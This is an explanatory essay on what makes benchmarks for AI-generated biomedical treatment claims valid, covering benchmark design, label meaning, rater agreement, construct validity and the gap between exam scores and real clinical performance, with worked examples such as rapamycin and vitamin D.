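# What makes a benchmark for AI-generated biomedical claims valid

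## Biomedical claims and the benchmarks that test them

A biomedical claim about an intervention is a statement that a drug, diet, supplement, device or procedure changes some health outcome. "Melatonin helps against jet lag" is one example. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now make such claims. Researchers estimate how often these claims are correct with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with recorded answers.

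In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) built training data for a small fact-checking model by having OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini generate claims from articles in PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index of medical papers. One claim was that aprotinin reduces blood loss during liver transplantation more than epsilon-aminocaproic acid, another drug surgeons use to limit bleeding. The source article was meant to support this claim. But the researchers also retrieved a second article, which compared the same two drugs in a large group of transplant patients, and in that study the patients given aminocaproic acid lost the least blood. The claim is fluent and specific, and nothing in it would alert a reader to the second article.

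### Where the evidence comes from

In a randomised controlled trial (RCT), researchers assign people to treatments at random and compare the outcomes. If the groups are large enough, random assignment should make them alike in everything except the treatment. The control group may receive a placebo or an existing drug. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the staff know who is receiving which treatment.

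In an observational study, researchers record what people take, eat or do, without assigning any of it, and then look at how their health turns out. This lets them study very large groups, and exposures that nobody could ethically assign, such as smoking. But people who take a supplement may differ from those who don't in age, income or general health, so the researchers have to adjust for such differences as best they can.

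In a systematic review, researchers fix a question and a method, search for every eligible study, appraise each one and combine the results. Cochrane, an international non-profit organisation, has long produced such reviews. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) puts the average time to complete one at 67 weeks.

A clinical guideline is a set of recommendations for clinicians. A panel, usually from a medical society or a health agency, writes it after reviewing the evidence, and may also consider side effects, cost and what patients prefer. Guidelines cite studies to support their statements, though not always correctly. Jin, Fang and colleagues used their model to flag suspect citations in recent guidelines, then checked 100 of them by hand. A significant proportion cited a source that doesn't support the statement,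 and many of these errors concerned treatment effects.

In animal and cell studies, researchers give a substance to mice, flies or cells in a dish, often to learn how it acts. *HealthFC* (Vladika, Schneider and Matthes, 2024) includes the example of cat's claw, a plant extract that people take for joint disease. Laboratory and animal work pointed to a possible anti-inflammatory effect, but the studies in patients were too few and too varied to show whether it helps.

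### The parts of a benchmark

Every benchmark has items, labels, a scoring rule and a reported score. *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt* used a very small one, in which two language models judged 20 clinical claims. One item, labelled "true", was that mercaptopurine is a treatment for keeping Crohn's disease in remission. Another, labelled "false", was that trifluoperazine is safe for patients with phaeochromocytoma, a rare adrenal tumour. Together, the labels are called the gold standard. The scoring rule turns each answer into points, here by checking whether the model's verdict matches the label, and the reported score summarises those points.

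The simplest reported score is accuracy, the share of items that a model labels correctly. When some labels are much more common than others, researchers often prefer macro-F1. For each label, they calculate precision (of the items the model gave that label, the share that were correct) and recall (of the items that should have that label, the share the model found). The F1 for that label is the harmonic mean of the two. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

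Scoring rules can penalize correct answers for being in the wrong format. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, ran 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks and noticed early on that models were losing points this way. Even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when the instructions called for a letter. They wrote a new grading function that accepts the letter, the text of the option, or both.

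### Exam questions

The best-known medical benchmark is probably MedQA. Jin, Pan and colleagues (*What Disease does this Patient Have?*, 2020) assembled it from real and mock medical licensing exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. It has 12,723 questions in English and about 48,000 in Chinese, each with four options. One item describes a 27-year-old man with three days of pain on urination, a recent unprotected sexual encounter, white blood cells in his urine and a negative urine culture. The task is to pick the most likely cause, and the labeled answer is *Chlamydia trachomatis*.

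That item tests diagnosis. *To Generate or to Retrieve?* (2024) includes an exam-style item about treatment, in which a woman 22 weeks pregnant has burning on urination and the options are ampicillin, ceftriaxone, doxycycline and nitrofurantoin. The label is nitrofurantoin. This implies a claim about an intervention, that nitrofurantoin is the best of the four for her, but the model never has to state the claim or give the evidence for it.

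In 2020 the best system answered 36.7% of the English MedQA questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. By May 2026 the average across all the models in Medmarks, including small ones, was 78.4%. Warner and colleagues describe the older collections of such questions as mostly saturated, meaning that the leading models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them. The average on MedXpertQA, a harder set, was still only about 24%.

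### Claims paired with published evidence

Another kind of benchmark supplies evidence with each claim and tests whether a model can identify how they relate. *Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduced SciFact, which was built from sentences in which scientists cite earlier papers. Annotators rewrote these sentences as short claims, each about a single finding, and an expert negated some so that the final set of 1,409 would also include refuted claims. Other annotators then read the abstract of each cited paper and chose between "supports", "refutes" and "no information". For example, one claim is that rapamycin slows ageing in fruit flies. The abstract reports that feeding the drug to adult *Drosophila* extended their lives, and the label is "supports".

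That label covers only one abstract. Wadden and colleagues point out that deciding whether a claim is true overall would take a systematic review by a team of experts.

HealthVer makes the difference easy to see. Sarrouti, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence-based Fact-Checking of Health-related Claims*, collected claims about COVID-19 from web search results and paired them with statements from scientific abstracts, 14,330 pairs in all. One claim is that vitamin D lowers the risk of COVID-19. A comparison across 51 countries found no correlation between vitamin D levels and recovery or death, and that pair has the label "refutes". Another study estimated infection rates of 21.6% among people who were probably deficient and 12.2% among those who probably were not, and that pair has the label "supports". Both labels are in the gold standard. (The two studies did not even measure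 the same outcome.)

The labels for the 750 claims in HealthFC come from Medizin Transparent, an Austrian fact-checking portal with ties to Cochrane. Its medical team looks for systematic reviews first and uses individual studies when there are none. The team's verdict is "refuted" on whether regular vitamin C prevents colds and "supported" on melatonin for jet lag. For claims with a definite verdict, the team also records the strength of the evidence on a three-point scale adapted from GRADE, a widely used system for rating certainty. More than half of the claims, 423, have the label "not enough information".

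This third label means different things across benchmarks. In SciFact, it means that the abstract does not address the claim. In HealthFC, it means that experts searched and found too little evidence, or none that was good enough. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (Deka and Singh, 2026) describes the two ways a model can get this label wrong: by taking any abstract on the right topic as support, or by taking missing evidence as contradiction.

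### Deriving labels from trial records

CliniFact avoids the expense of expert annotation by generating claims from trial registry data. For *A dataset for evaluating clinical research claims in large language models*, Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025) downloaded 57,422 trials with posted results from ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry. They kept trials that compared an experimental group with a comparator group and reported a p-value for the main outcome. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatments were equal.) They then used a template to turn each comparison into a sentence naming the intervention, the comparator, the type of statistical test and the outcome. They left out the patient population, although it is one of the four parts of PICO, the usual scheme for a treatment question, because abstracts do not typically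 state it.

The labels are determined by whether the registry reports any p-value below 0.05 for the comparison and whether the people who registered the trial listed the linked paper as reporting its results or only as background. A results paper gives the label "evidence" if there is a significant p-value and "inconclusive" if there isn't. A background paper gives "not enough information" whatever the trial found.

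| Claim | Linked abstract | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Cilostazol is non-inferior or equivalent to aspirin for preventing stroke | Reports results: cilostazol seems no worse, and might be better | Evidence |
| A nerve block beats an injection around the joint for pain the day after surgery | Reports results: mean pain 2.9 against 3.0, p = 0.76 | Inconclusive |
| Topiramate beats placebo at reducing drinking days | Background: a trial of combined treatments for alcohol dependence | Not enough information |

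Thinning out the third group, which was far larger than the others, left 1,970 instances from 992 trials. Reviewers then checked the 394 test instances by hand and replaced the automatic labels with their own, which matched only 80% of the time. The other 1,576 instances were not revised, so it seems fair to expect a similar rate of mismatch among them. The automatic labeling rule is rough. One significant p-value among several is enough to satisfy it, and, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, the rule does not record which group did better.

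CliniFact also shows why an accuracy score needs a baseline. In the test portion, 227 of the 394 labels are "not enough information", so always giving that answer would be 57.6% accurate. Llama3-70B, the most accurate text-generating model that Zhang and colleagues tried, reached 53.6% after further training on CliniFact examples. Meditron-70B, a medical model, got 28.7% after the same training, with a macro-F1 of 14.9%, exactly the scores that answering "evidence" every time would produce. BioBERT, a much smaller model that only classifies text, reached 80.2%. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

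### Questions from systematic reviews and free-text answers

Polzak and colleagues built MedEvidence, a benchmark of 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. The model receives the studies behind a review's conclusion, in full or as abstracts, but never the review. It must choose one of five answers: the outcome is higher, lower or no different under the treatment, the effect is uncertain, or the data are insufficient. One question compares catheter closure of a hole in the heart with medical therapy for preventing stroke, and the label is "no difference". An answer is correct only if it matches the label exactly. DeepSeek V3 scored 62.4% in 2025.

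Real users get paragraphs, though, and a paragraph can't be graded with a single label. Some benchmarks therefore score free text against a rubric, a list of criteria worth points. A hypothetical rubric for the question "Does melatonin help with jet lag?" gives 5 points for saying that trials suggest a benefit over placebo, 3 for warning about drowsiness and 2 for asking about other medicines. An answer that meets the first and last criteria earns 7 of the 10 points. According to DHInsights, OpenAI's HealthBench uses 48,562 criteria, and a language model decides which of them an answer meets.

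### Agreement between raters

Where people set the labels, one wants to know whether other people would have set the same ones. Raw agreement flatters the raters, since two people who guess will often coincide. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters agree on 85 of 100 claims and each calls half of the claims true. By chance, both would say "true" a quarter of the time and both "false" another quarter, so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. Kappa depends heavily on the balance of the labels. If both raters called 90% of claims true, chance agreement would be 0.82, and the same 85% agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.17.

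The published kappa values for agreement between annotators are 0.75 for SciFact, 0.76 for HealthVer and 0.85 for the CliniFact test labels. HealthFC's 0.72 is not comparable, because it measures whether two annotators picked the same evidence sentences and does not test the medical verdicts. Even when kappa is high, both annotators may have made the same mistake.

### Relying on a misleading score

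*Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification* (Kumar, 2026) shows how a developer could mistakenly reveal a label through a model's input. Kumar trained small models on SciFact and gave them only the evidence sentences that annotators had marked. Claims labeled "not enough information" have no such sentences, so their evidence field was blank, and the models could identify the label from that alone. Wadden and colleagues had filled that gap in their own system with the most similar sentences from the abstract. Every model Kumar trained scored 100% on that label. One of them, Mistral-7B, reached a macro-F1 of 88.4%, compared with 85.6% for GPT-4o, at about a fortieth of the cost.

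A developer with only those numbers would choose Mistral. On HealthVer, where inconclusive claims come with real text, Mistral's score fell to 44.4%, and its F1 on "not enough information" fell from 100% to 20.1%. GPT-4o scored 53.2%. On SciFact, some of GPT-4o's sensible answers had counted as errors. For example, GPT-4o rejected the false claim that statins raise cholesterol, but the label was "not enough information" because the evidence field was empty.

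Kumar measured models, not patients, so harm to patients is an inference, though a reasonable one. A clinician may see a single overall score for a tool that looks up papers and writes a verdict with supporting text. Deka and Singh found that adding PubMed abstracts helped models on claims from the research literature, such as SciFact's, but often distracted them on broader public-health claims. A good score on research claims could therefore lead the clinician to trust the tool on public-health claims, where it may attach a plausible passage to a wrong verdict.

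Most patients never see a benchmark score, only a product that somebody chose because of it. One baseline model that Vladika and colleagues tested on HealthFC had to judge whether cat's claw improves joint disease. It selected the sentence about laboratory and animal studies, missed the sentence saying that studies in patients allow no reliable estimate, and returned "supported". A patient who got that answer might well buy the extract and perhaps put off a treatment that works.

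## What it means for a benchmark score to be valid

A benchmark score is valid to the extent that it supports the conclusion people draw from it. That conclusion is usually about an ability that nobody can observe directly, such as weighing evidence on treatments. Psychologists call such an ability or trait a construct. They faced the problem of measuring constructs, such as intelligence and depression, long before AI researchers did, and they developed most of the useful concepts for dealing with it.

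Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the term construct validity in a 1955 paper on psychological tests. Anyone can check a new thermometer against an old one, but no such instrument exists for depression, so researchers check whether a depression test's scores rise and fall with the things that ought to accompany depression. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to medical AI. Its running example is the Beck Depression Inventory, a 1960s questionnaire. The questionnaire's scores should correlate with other measures of depression (convergent validity) and not with measures of unrelated traits (discriminant validity). Likewise, two benchmarks for weighing evidence should rank models in roughly the same order. If one of them ranks models by how well they follow formatting instructions, it is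 not measuring how well they weigh evidence.

### Validity belongs to an interpretation

Cronbach and Meehl treated construct validity as one of three types of validity. The psychologist Samuel Messick later argued that the other two, content validity and criterion validity, are kinds of evidence for construct validity. He also argued that researchers validate an interpretation of the scores, not the test itself. Cronbach came to agree. The Educational Testing Service, which runs the TOEFL and GRE exams, now designs its tests according to this view.

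A high MedQA score might be good evidence that a model remembers textbook medicine and poor evidence that its advice about supplements is right. Whether MedQA is valid therefore depends on what the score is supposed to show. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction in *Measuring what Matters* for GSM8K, a well-known set of school arithmetic problems. They consider it generally valid for grade-school maths, but want more clarity when people use the result as evidence of "logical reasoning".

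In a review of 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences, 29 experts filled in a questionnaire on each one. Most of the benchmark papers (78%) defined the construct, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. These percentages are somewhat rough, since reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers reviewed twice (0.52 on a statistic similar to kappa).

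### Reliability, content validity and criterion validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements give the same result. A blood pressure cuff that is too small for the patient's arm will read too high every time, so it can be reliable and still wrong. Similarly, a program that gives the same answer to every CliniFact claim will get the same score on every run without reading any trials. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, treats reliability as necessary for validity but not sufficient.

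A test has content validity if its items represent the whole domain it is meant to measure. A researcher compared the Beck Depression Inventory with the nine symptoms of depression in the psychiatric manual of the time and found that it covered six well, changes in sleep and eating only partly, and agitation not at all. For a benchmark of treatment claims, the domain would include diets, supplements and procedures as well as drugs, and many treatments that don't work.

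Criterion validity is the degree to which scores predict some outside result that people care about. For the Beck inventory, this might be a psychiatrist's diagnosis made at about the same time, or a suicide attempt years later. For a medical benchmark, an obvious criterion is whether the model gives correct answers about real patients.

### Two ways to fail

A benchmark can leave out part of the construct, or it can reward something outside it. Specialists in testing call these construct under-representation and construct-irrelevant variance.

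Alaa and colleagues compared MedQA's questions with notes from a large academic hospital and found that the questions leaned towards diagnosis and away from treatment. The hospital notes also mentioned far more medical concepts, many of them irrelevant to the decision, so the exam leaves out most of the work of picking out the relevant ones. Bean and colleagues give an example from mathematics. If a benchmark reuses an exam that students sit without calculators, the exam writers will have chosen numbers that are easy to work with, and the score will not predict how a model handles large numbers. About 39% of the benchmarks in their review relied at least partly on whatever data was convenient.

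The blank evidence fields in Kumar's version of SciFact are a clear example of the second fault. A more common example is requiring a structured output format, which can itself be hard for a model to produce. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed have this requirement.

Multiple-choice questions have both faults. They don't test whether a model can come up with the possible treatments on its own, and they let it gain points by elimination and guessing. When Alaa and colleagues increased the number of options on MedQA questions, every model's accuracy fell.

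### From a score to relying on a model

Suppose a developer reports that a model scored 90% on a benchmark of treatment claims, and a hospital concludes that its doctors can rely on the model's claims about treatments. The hospital's conclusion depends on roughly the following premises.

Premise 1: The model's accuracy on items of this kind is about 90%.

Premise 2: The labels are right, and the scoring rule gives credit to right answers only.

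Premise 3: The model earned its score through the ability in question, and not by remembering the items or picking up accidental clues.

Premise 4: The items are representative of the claims that the hospital's doctors will ask about.

Premise 5: The model performs as well in use as it did in the test.

Premise 6: The errors that remain are few enough, and mild enough, for the hospital to accept.

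Conclusion: The hospital's doctors can rely on the model's claims about treatments.

Premise 1 depends on the number of items. With 100 items, a score of 90% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 83% to 94%, at the 95% confidence level. With 1,000 items, the range narrows to about 88% to 92%. Developers can report such ranges with little effort, but only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

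Testing premise 2 involves having independent experts check a sample of labels against the underlying evidence. If an automated grader does the scoring, it also involves measuring how often clinicians agree with the grader. Testing premise 3 involves running the model on new items it cannot have seen, and doing control runs in which researchers remove the evidence and see whether the score drops.

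Premise 4 needs a record of what doctors actually ask, and the mix of true and false claims affects how often a model is right when it calls a claim true. Suppose half the claims in the benchmark are true, and the model judges 90% of the true ones and 90% of the false ones correctly. When it calls a claim true, it is right 90% of the time. Now suppose people in practice ask mostly about remedies that don't work, and only one claim in ten is true. Out of 1,000 claims, the model will correctly accept 90 of the 100 true ones and wrongly accept 90 of the 900 false ones. Its accuracy is still 90%, but a claim it calls true is now as likely to be false as true.

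Premise 5 needs a comparison with real use. Premise 6 needs a breakdown of the errors by how much harm they could do, since recommending a drug that the patient must not take is worse than overstating the benefit of a harmless herbal tea. Premise 6 also depends on how much risk is acceptable, which the hospital has to decide for itself.

### Testing MedQA against patient records

Alaa and colleagues tested premise 5 directly. For each MedQA question whose answer was a drug or a diagnosis, they found ten real patient notes in which the doctor's assessment and plan included the same drug or diagnosis. They compared each model's accuracy on the exam questions with its accuracy on the matched cases.

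GPT-4 scored 71% on MedQA but 28% on the real cases, while Llama 3 fell only from 54% to 48%. PMY MedLlama, a specialised model, had the highest MedQA score, 75%, but got 36% of the real cases right. Alaa and colleagues describe the correlation between the two sets of scores as modest, but this seems to overstate it, since the rank correlation for the seven models they list is roughly zero.

They also calculated how often each model was right on real cases that matched an exam question it had answered correctly. If the exam predicted practice perfectly, this figure would be close to 100%. For GPT-4 it was 29%, and a correct exam answer gave almost no information about whether the model would be right on the matching cases. Correct answers were more informative for the other models. Llama 3 was right on 56% of the matching cases, 8 points above its overall accuracy on real cases, and for the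 weakest model the difference was 14 points.

This was meant as a proof of concept, and there are several reasons not to rely on the exact numbers. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, which lowered its score. Matching cases by a shared drug or diagnosis is crude. The criterion is also flawed, since a doctor's note records what the doctor decided, which may not have been the only reasonable choice or even a good one. The models are also old now. Still, any hospital could cheaply repeat the experiment on current models. Alaa and colleagues propose that hospitals do this and report how well each public benchmark predicts results on their own records, which they would not have to share.

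### The gap between knowledge and practice

Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, looked for the same problem across the whole field. They found 39 medical benchmarks in the literature up to August 2025 and classed 21 as tests of knowledge, 15 as tests of practice and 3 as a mixture. Leading models scored 84% to 90% on questions in the style of the US licensing exam, 45% to 69% on the practice tests and 40% to 50% on safety assessments.

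Subtracting one range from the other doesn't measure the gap, because the scores are not on the same scale. The practice figures include 46% on a set of diagnostic cases, 70% on tasks in a simulated records system and 60% on HealthBench, which is a share of rubric points, not of correct answers. Gong and colleagues did not pool the results for this reason. A test can also produce lower scores because it is harder or graded more strictly, without being any closer to practice. In one comparison they cite that keeps the task fixed, diagnostic accuracy was 82% when models read a written case summary and 62.7% when they had to work through a conversation with a patient.

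Gong and colleagues conclude that exam scores are a misleading guide to clinical readiness and that nobody should yet deploy these models without human oversight. The first claim fits well with the hospital experiment. The second doesn't follow from the size of the gap alone, because it also depends on how well doctors do on the same tasks and how much harm the errors cause.

### Auditing the benchmarks

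The premises about labels and memorisation depend on how developers build their benchmarks. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedCheck, a checklist of 46 criteria covering a benchmark's design through to its long-term maintenance, and applies it to 56 medical benchmarks. A language model first scored each criterion as not met, partially met or fully met, based on the benchmark's paper and documentation. Three language-processing researchers with experience in clinical informatics then reviewed and adjusted the scores, settling disagreements by discussion.

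| Shortcoming | Benchmarks (of 56) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Did not address contamination | 49 | 88% |
| Data not diverse or representative enough | 37 | 66% |
| No clear data audit or expert review | 31 | 55% |
| Aligned with no formal medical standard | 28 | 50% |
| Safety and fairness not part of the design | 25 | 45% |
| Evaluated only one dimension, such as accuracy | 19 | 34% |

The team worked only from public material. A developer who had experts check every label but never reported it would get a poor mark, so the figures may overstate how bad the benchmarks are. But a benchmark's users also have only the public material, and an unreported check gives them no reason for confidence. Separately, people who start from a machine's scores may be slow to change them.

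The shortcomings also differ in importance. The formal standards Chen and colleagues mean are mostly coding systems, such as the International Classification of Diseases. These help when a benchmark has to work with hospital software, but a question about vitamin C and colds can be sound without a code. The lack of expert review is much more serious for treatment claims, since it leaves premise 2 unsupported in over half of the benchmarks. The contamination figure means that premise 3 is also unsupported in nearly all of them.

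### Two studies, two winners

Many hospitals are asking whether doctors get better answers from a general-purpose model or a specialised clinical tool. In June 2026 two research groups published opposite answers. In *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Vishwanath and colleagues (2026) favoured the general-purpose models. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) favoured OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians that draws on the medical literature. Vishwanath's group also tested UpToDate Expert AI, from the publisher of a widely used clinical reference work.

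| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Real queries | 100, which clinicians had sent to their hospital's own GPT system | 620, which physicians had sent to OpenEvidence |
| Public items | 500 from MedQA, 500 from HealthBench | 187 from HealthBench |
| General-purpose models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Physician graders | 12 | 149, matched to questions by specialty |
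| Method for real queries | Score each answer from 1 to 4 | Compare two answers side by side |
| Qualities judged | Correctness, completeness, safety, clarity | Accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability, completeness |
| Result on real queries | Gemini 3.62, GPT 3.54, Claude 3.52, OpenEvidence 3.24, UpToDate 3.17 | On accuracy: OpenEvidence +24.7, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1, GPT −21.1 |

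The accuracy figures from Feng and colleagues are win differences: the percentage of comparisons that a system won minus the percentage that it lost.

The origin of the queries may explain some of the disagreement. Each group drew queries from users of the kind of system that went on to win, and clinicians may well ask a general chatbot different questions than they ask a medical search tool. Query origin can't explain all of the disagreement, because both groups also used HealthBench and got opposite results there too. In Feng's study, OpenEvidence had an accuracy win difference of +14.1 on the HealthBench questions.

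The graders also differed. For HealthBench, Vishwanath and colleagues took the majority vote of three language models, the same three general-purpose models they were testing. That looks suspicious, but it doesn't settle the matter either, because when Feng and colleagues asked general-purpose models to judge the same pairs of answers as the physicians, their judgments generally matched the physicians' on which system was best.

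The remaining differences are in method. An answer scores well on a rubric if it contains the points the rubric's writers expected, while in a side-by-side comparison physicians apply their own standards. Vishwanath and colleagues typed their questions into OpenEvidence's website in September 2025 and February 2026. Feng and colleagues used a direct software connection in June 2026, possibly to a better version of the product. Neither study varied one of these factors while holding the others fixed.

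The two groups also measured different constructs. Vishwanath and colleagues scored clarity, OpenEvidence's weakest point (2.84 out of 4), and concluded that its problem was communication rather than knowledge. Feng and colleagues did not ask about clarity but asked two questions about sources. OpenEvidence's largest win difference, +38.8, was for source quality, although in the main analysis the physicians judged source quality from the text of the answers, without seeing the citations.

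Both groups asked about correctness, but the scores reflect physicians' impressions. In Feng's study, the median time for a comparison was 127 seconds, which is enough to read two answers but hardly enough to look anything up. Physicians also tended to rate longer answers as more accurate, and GPT-5.5, which came last, gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons. Physicians often disagreed, too. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of the five qualities in Feng's study and 0.09 for verifiability. In Vishwanath's study, agreement on individual answers was only 0.10 to 0.20 on a similar statistic, although all 12 physicians ranked the general-purpose models above the clinical tools overall.

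Both studies have also drawn complaints about bias. One of the journal's reviewers objected that Vishwanath and colleagues had tested an OpenAI model on an OpenAI benchmark with an OpenAI grader, and that all the models might have seen the public items in training. The researchers responded with the three-model panel and the 100 private queries. The reviewer thought this was an improvement and wanted the physicians' ratings treated as the main evidence. OpenEvidence has demanded a retraction. According to Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, the company alleges that the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, stands by the study and says the team disclosed its relevant interests. In the other study, OpenEvidence supplied the queries, ran the survey and paid the physicians, although none of the researchers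 work for it. It emailed the survey to 12,000 physicians, and 149 completed it. OpenEvidence still led among physicians without an account, but by a smaller margin.

Both results may well be accurate about what these physicians preferred under these conditions. But neither group checked the answers against graded evidence, so neither result shows which kind of system makes more accurate claims about treatments.

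### When an imperfect test still ranks models

Defenders of benchmarks often reply that a benchmark can be useful without measuring clinical ability well, as long as better models get higher scores. Gong and colleagues point out that benchmarks are cheap and repeatable and allow standard comparisons between models and over time. Alaa and colleagues expect benchmarks to remain in use because most researchers can't test a model inside a hospital.

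A flaw that affects all models equally generally doesn't change their ranking, provided the benchmark has enough items to detect the smaller gaps between scores. Suppose that every item has two possible answers and 10% of the labels are wrong at random. A model that is right 95% of the time will score 86%, and one that is right 90% of the time will score 82%. Both scores are too low and the gap has shrunk from 5 points to 4, but the order is correct.

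Many flaws affect some models more than others. If one developer's training data included the test items and another's did not, the ranking partly reflects that difference. An automated grader may also favour its own answers, as GPT-5.5 did in Feng's study. Its ranking of the four systems had an average correlation of −0.2 with the physicians' ranking, compared with −0.07 for a panel of three models. These graders could usually identify the best system, but their ordering of the rest was of little use.

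A ranking is also unreliable when the benchmark is saturated, and it may not hold on another task. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports both problems. Ten models scored within seven items of each other on 319 questions about guidelines, and OpenEvidence ranked seventh on tidy written scenarios but first on real laboratory reports.

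A ranking of models is most trustworthy when their scores differ a lot, none has seen the test items, all run under the same conditions, and the task is close to the intended use. The rise in the best MedQA scores since 2020 probably reflects a gain in medical knowledge, even if memorisation accounts for some of the rise. A two-point lead on MedQA today is weak evidence that one model will answer questions about a drug better than another.

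Even a correct ranking would not establish the hospital's conclusion, because premise 6 is about how many errors a model makes, not whether another model makes more. In Feng's study, physicians preferred OpenEvidence to Claude Opus 4.8 on accuracy in 38% of comparisons and preferred Claude less often. Those results are possible whether the two systems' claims were nearly all correct or often wrong.

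## Which claims can be given a right answer

Before a benchmark's developers can label a claim, they have to make it precise enough for evidence to count for or against it. Rapamycin is a drug that transplant patients take to suppress their immune systems, and it interests researchers on ageing because it makes mice live longer. Two careful experts could read the same studies and still disagree about the claim "rapamycin slows ageing", for example, because it doesn't specify who takes the drug, how much they take, or what counts as slower ageing.

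### The parts of a treatment claim

Researchers usually specify a claim with PICO, which stands for population, intervention, comparator and outcome. The population is the group that receives the treatment. The intervention is the treatment, including the dose. The comparator is what the other group gets, such as a placebo, another drug or nothing. The outcome is what the researchers measure. Most claims also need a time, since a benefit at six months may be gone after a year.

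The parts don't all have to be equally narrow. Guidance on systematic reviews from the International Continence Society (ICS) gives the example of a review that precisely defines one stage of breast cancer and compares the treatments for it. Another review might precisely define a single drug and accept any stage.

A claim also has to make a single factual point. Wadden and colleagues would split the claim that coronavirus droplets can travel six feet and stay in the air for three hours, because one half could be true without the other. They exclude opinions, such as the view that the government should make people stand six feet apart.

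Even a precise claim may not be directly comparable with the evidence. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, give the example of a claim that adults may take 400 mg of ibuprofen every six hours, checked against a source that gives the dose as 5 to 10 mg per kilogram of body weight. The two doses agree only for adults who weigh between 40 and 80 kg, so the label depends on a body weight that the claim leaves out.

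### Making the rapamycin claim precise

*Bench to bedside* (Lamming, 2026) reviews the animal and human studies of rapamycin. *Influence of rapamycin on safety and healthspan metrics after one year* (Moel, Harinath and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the human trials, PEARL, in which 114 healthy adults completed 48 weeks on a weekly dose of 5 mg, 10 mg or a placebo. The table shows six ways to fill in the missing parts of the loose claim.

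| Precise claim | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Female mice that eat food with 42 parts per million of rapamycin from nine months of age live longer than untreated females | Median lifespan 26% longer | Supported |
| Male mice of the same stock that eat food with 4.7 parts per million from the same age live longer than untreated males | 3% longer, not statistically significant | Uncertain |
| Healthy women who take 10 mg a week for 48 weeks gain more lean mass than women on placebo | About 6 percentage points more, with eight women on this dose | Supported, by one small trial |
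| Healthy men who take 10 mg a week for 48 weeks lose more visceral fat than men on placebo | Anything from 35 points better to 26 points worse | Uncertain |
| Sedentary adults who exercise and take 6 mg a week for 13 weeks can do more chair stands than those on placebo | They did fewer | Refuted |
| Healthy adults who take rapamycin for 20 years live longer than those who don't | No such trial | No studies |

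Each label is based on at most one study, so a systematic review might change some of them. But someone could defend any of four labels for the original sentence, depending on which row they picked.

The comparator and the time can change a label even within one trial. After 24 weeks in PEARL, men on 5 mg had done significantly better on visceral fat, the fat around the organs, than men on 10 mg. The difference from placebo was smaller and not significant, and by 48 weeks the 5 mg group did not differ significantly from either of the others. (With so many comparisons, the 24-week result may just be chance.)

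A stated dose can also mislead. The PEARL researchers used rapamycin compounded by a pharmacy and learned during the trial that it produced only about a third of the blood concentration of the commercial product. Their 10 mg was therefore equivalent to about 3.3 mg in commercial tablets, so a claim about "10 mg a week" needs to specify the formulation.

The outcome is probably the hardest part to define, because researchers have no agreed measure of ageing. Lamming cites an extensive study of male mice, which concluded that rapamycin acted mainly on cancer and left the "rate of aging" unaffected. Two developers could reasonably give the same claim opposite labels if one took lifespan as the outcome and the other took the rate of ageing.

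### What a label can mean

Once a claim is precise, a developer still has to decide what its label will mean. A source label means a particular document supports the claim, an evidence label means all the relevant studies, taken together, support it, and a truth label means the claim is true.

*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, in people who had had a heart attack. Only five of the trials found a statistically significant effect, but when other researchers pooled the results, they found that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%.

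Suppose a developer pairs the claim that these drugs reduce deaths after a heart attack with one of the other 19 trials. The source label would be something like "inconclusive". The evidence label is "supported" after the pooling, but a careful expert would probably have called the evidence uncertain before it. The truth label didn't change, because the drugs were presumably saving lives all along.

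Source labels can also contradict each other, as they do in HealthVer for vitamin D and COVID-19. SciFact's rules allow contradictory labels too, though none of its claims has them.

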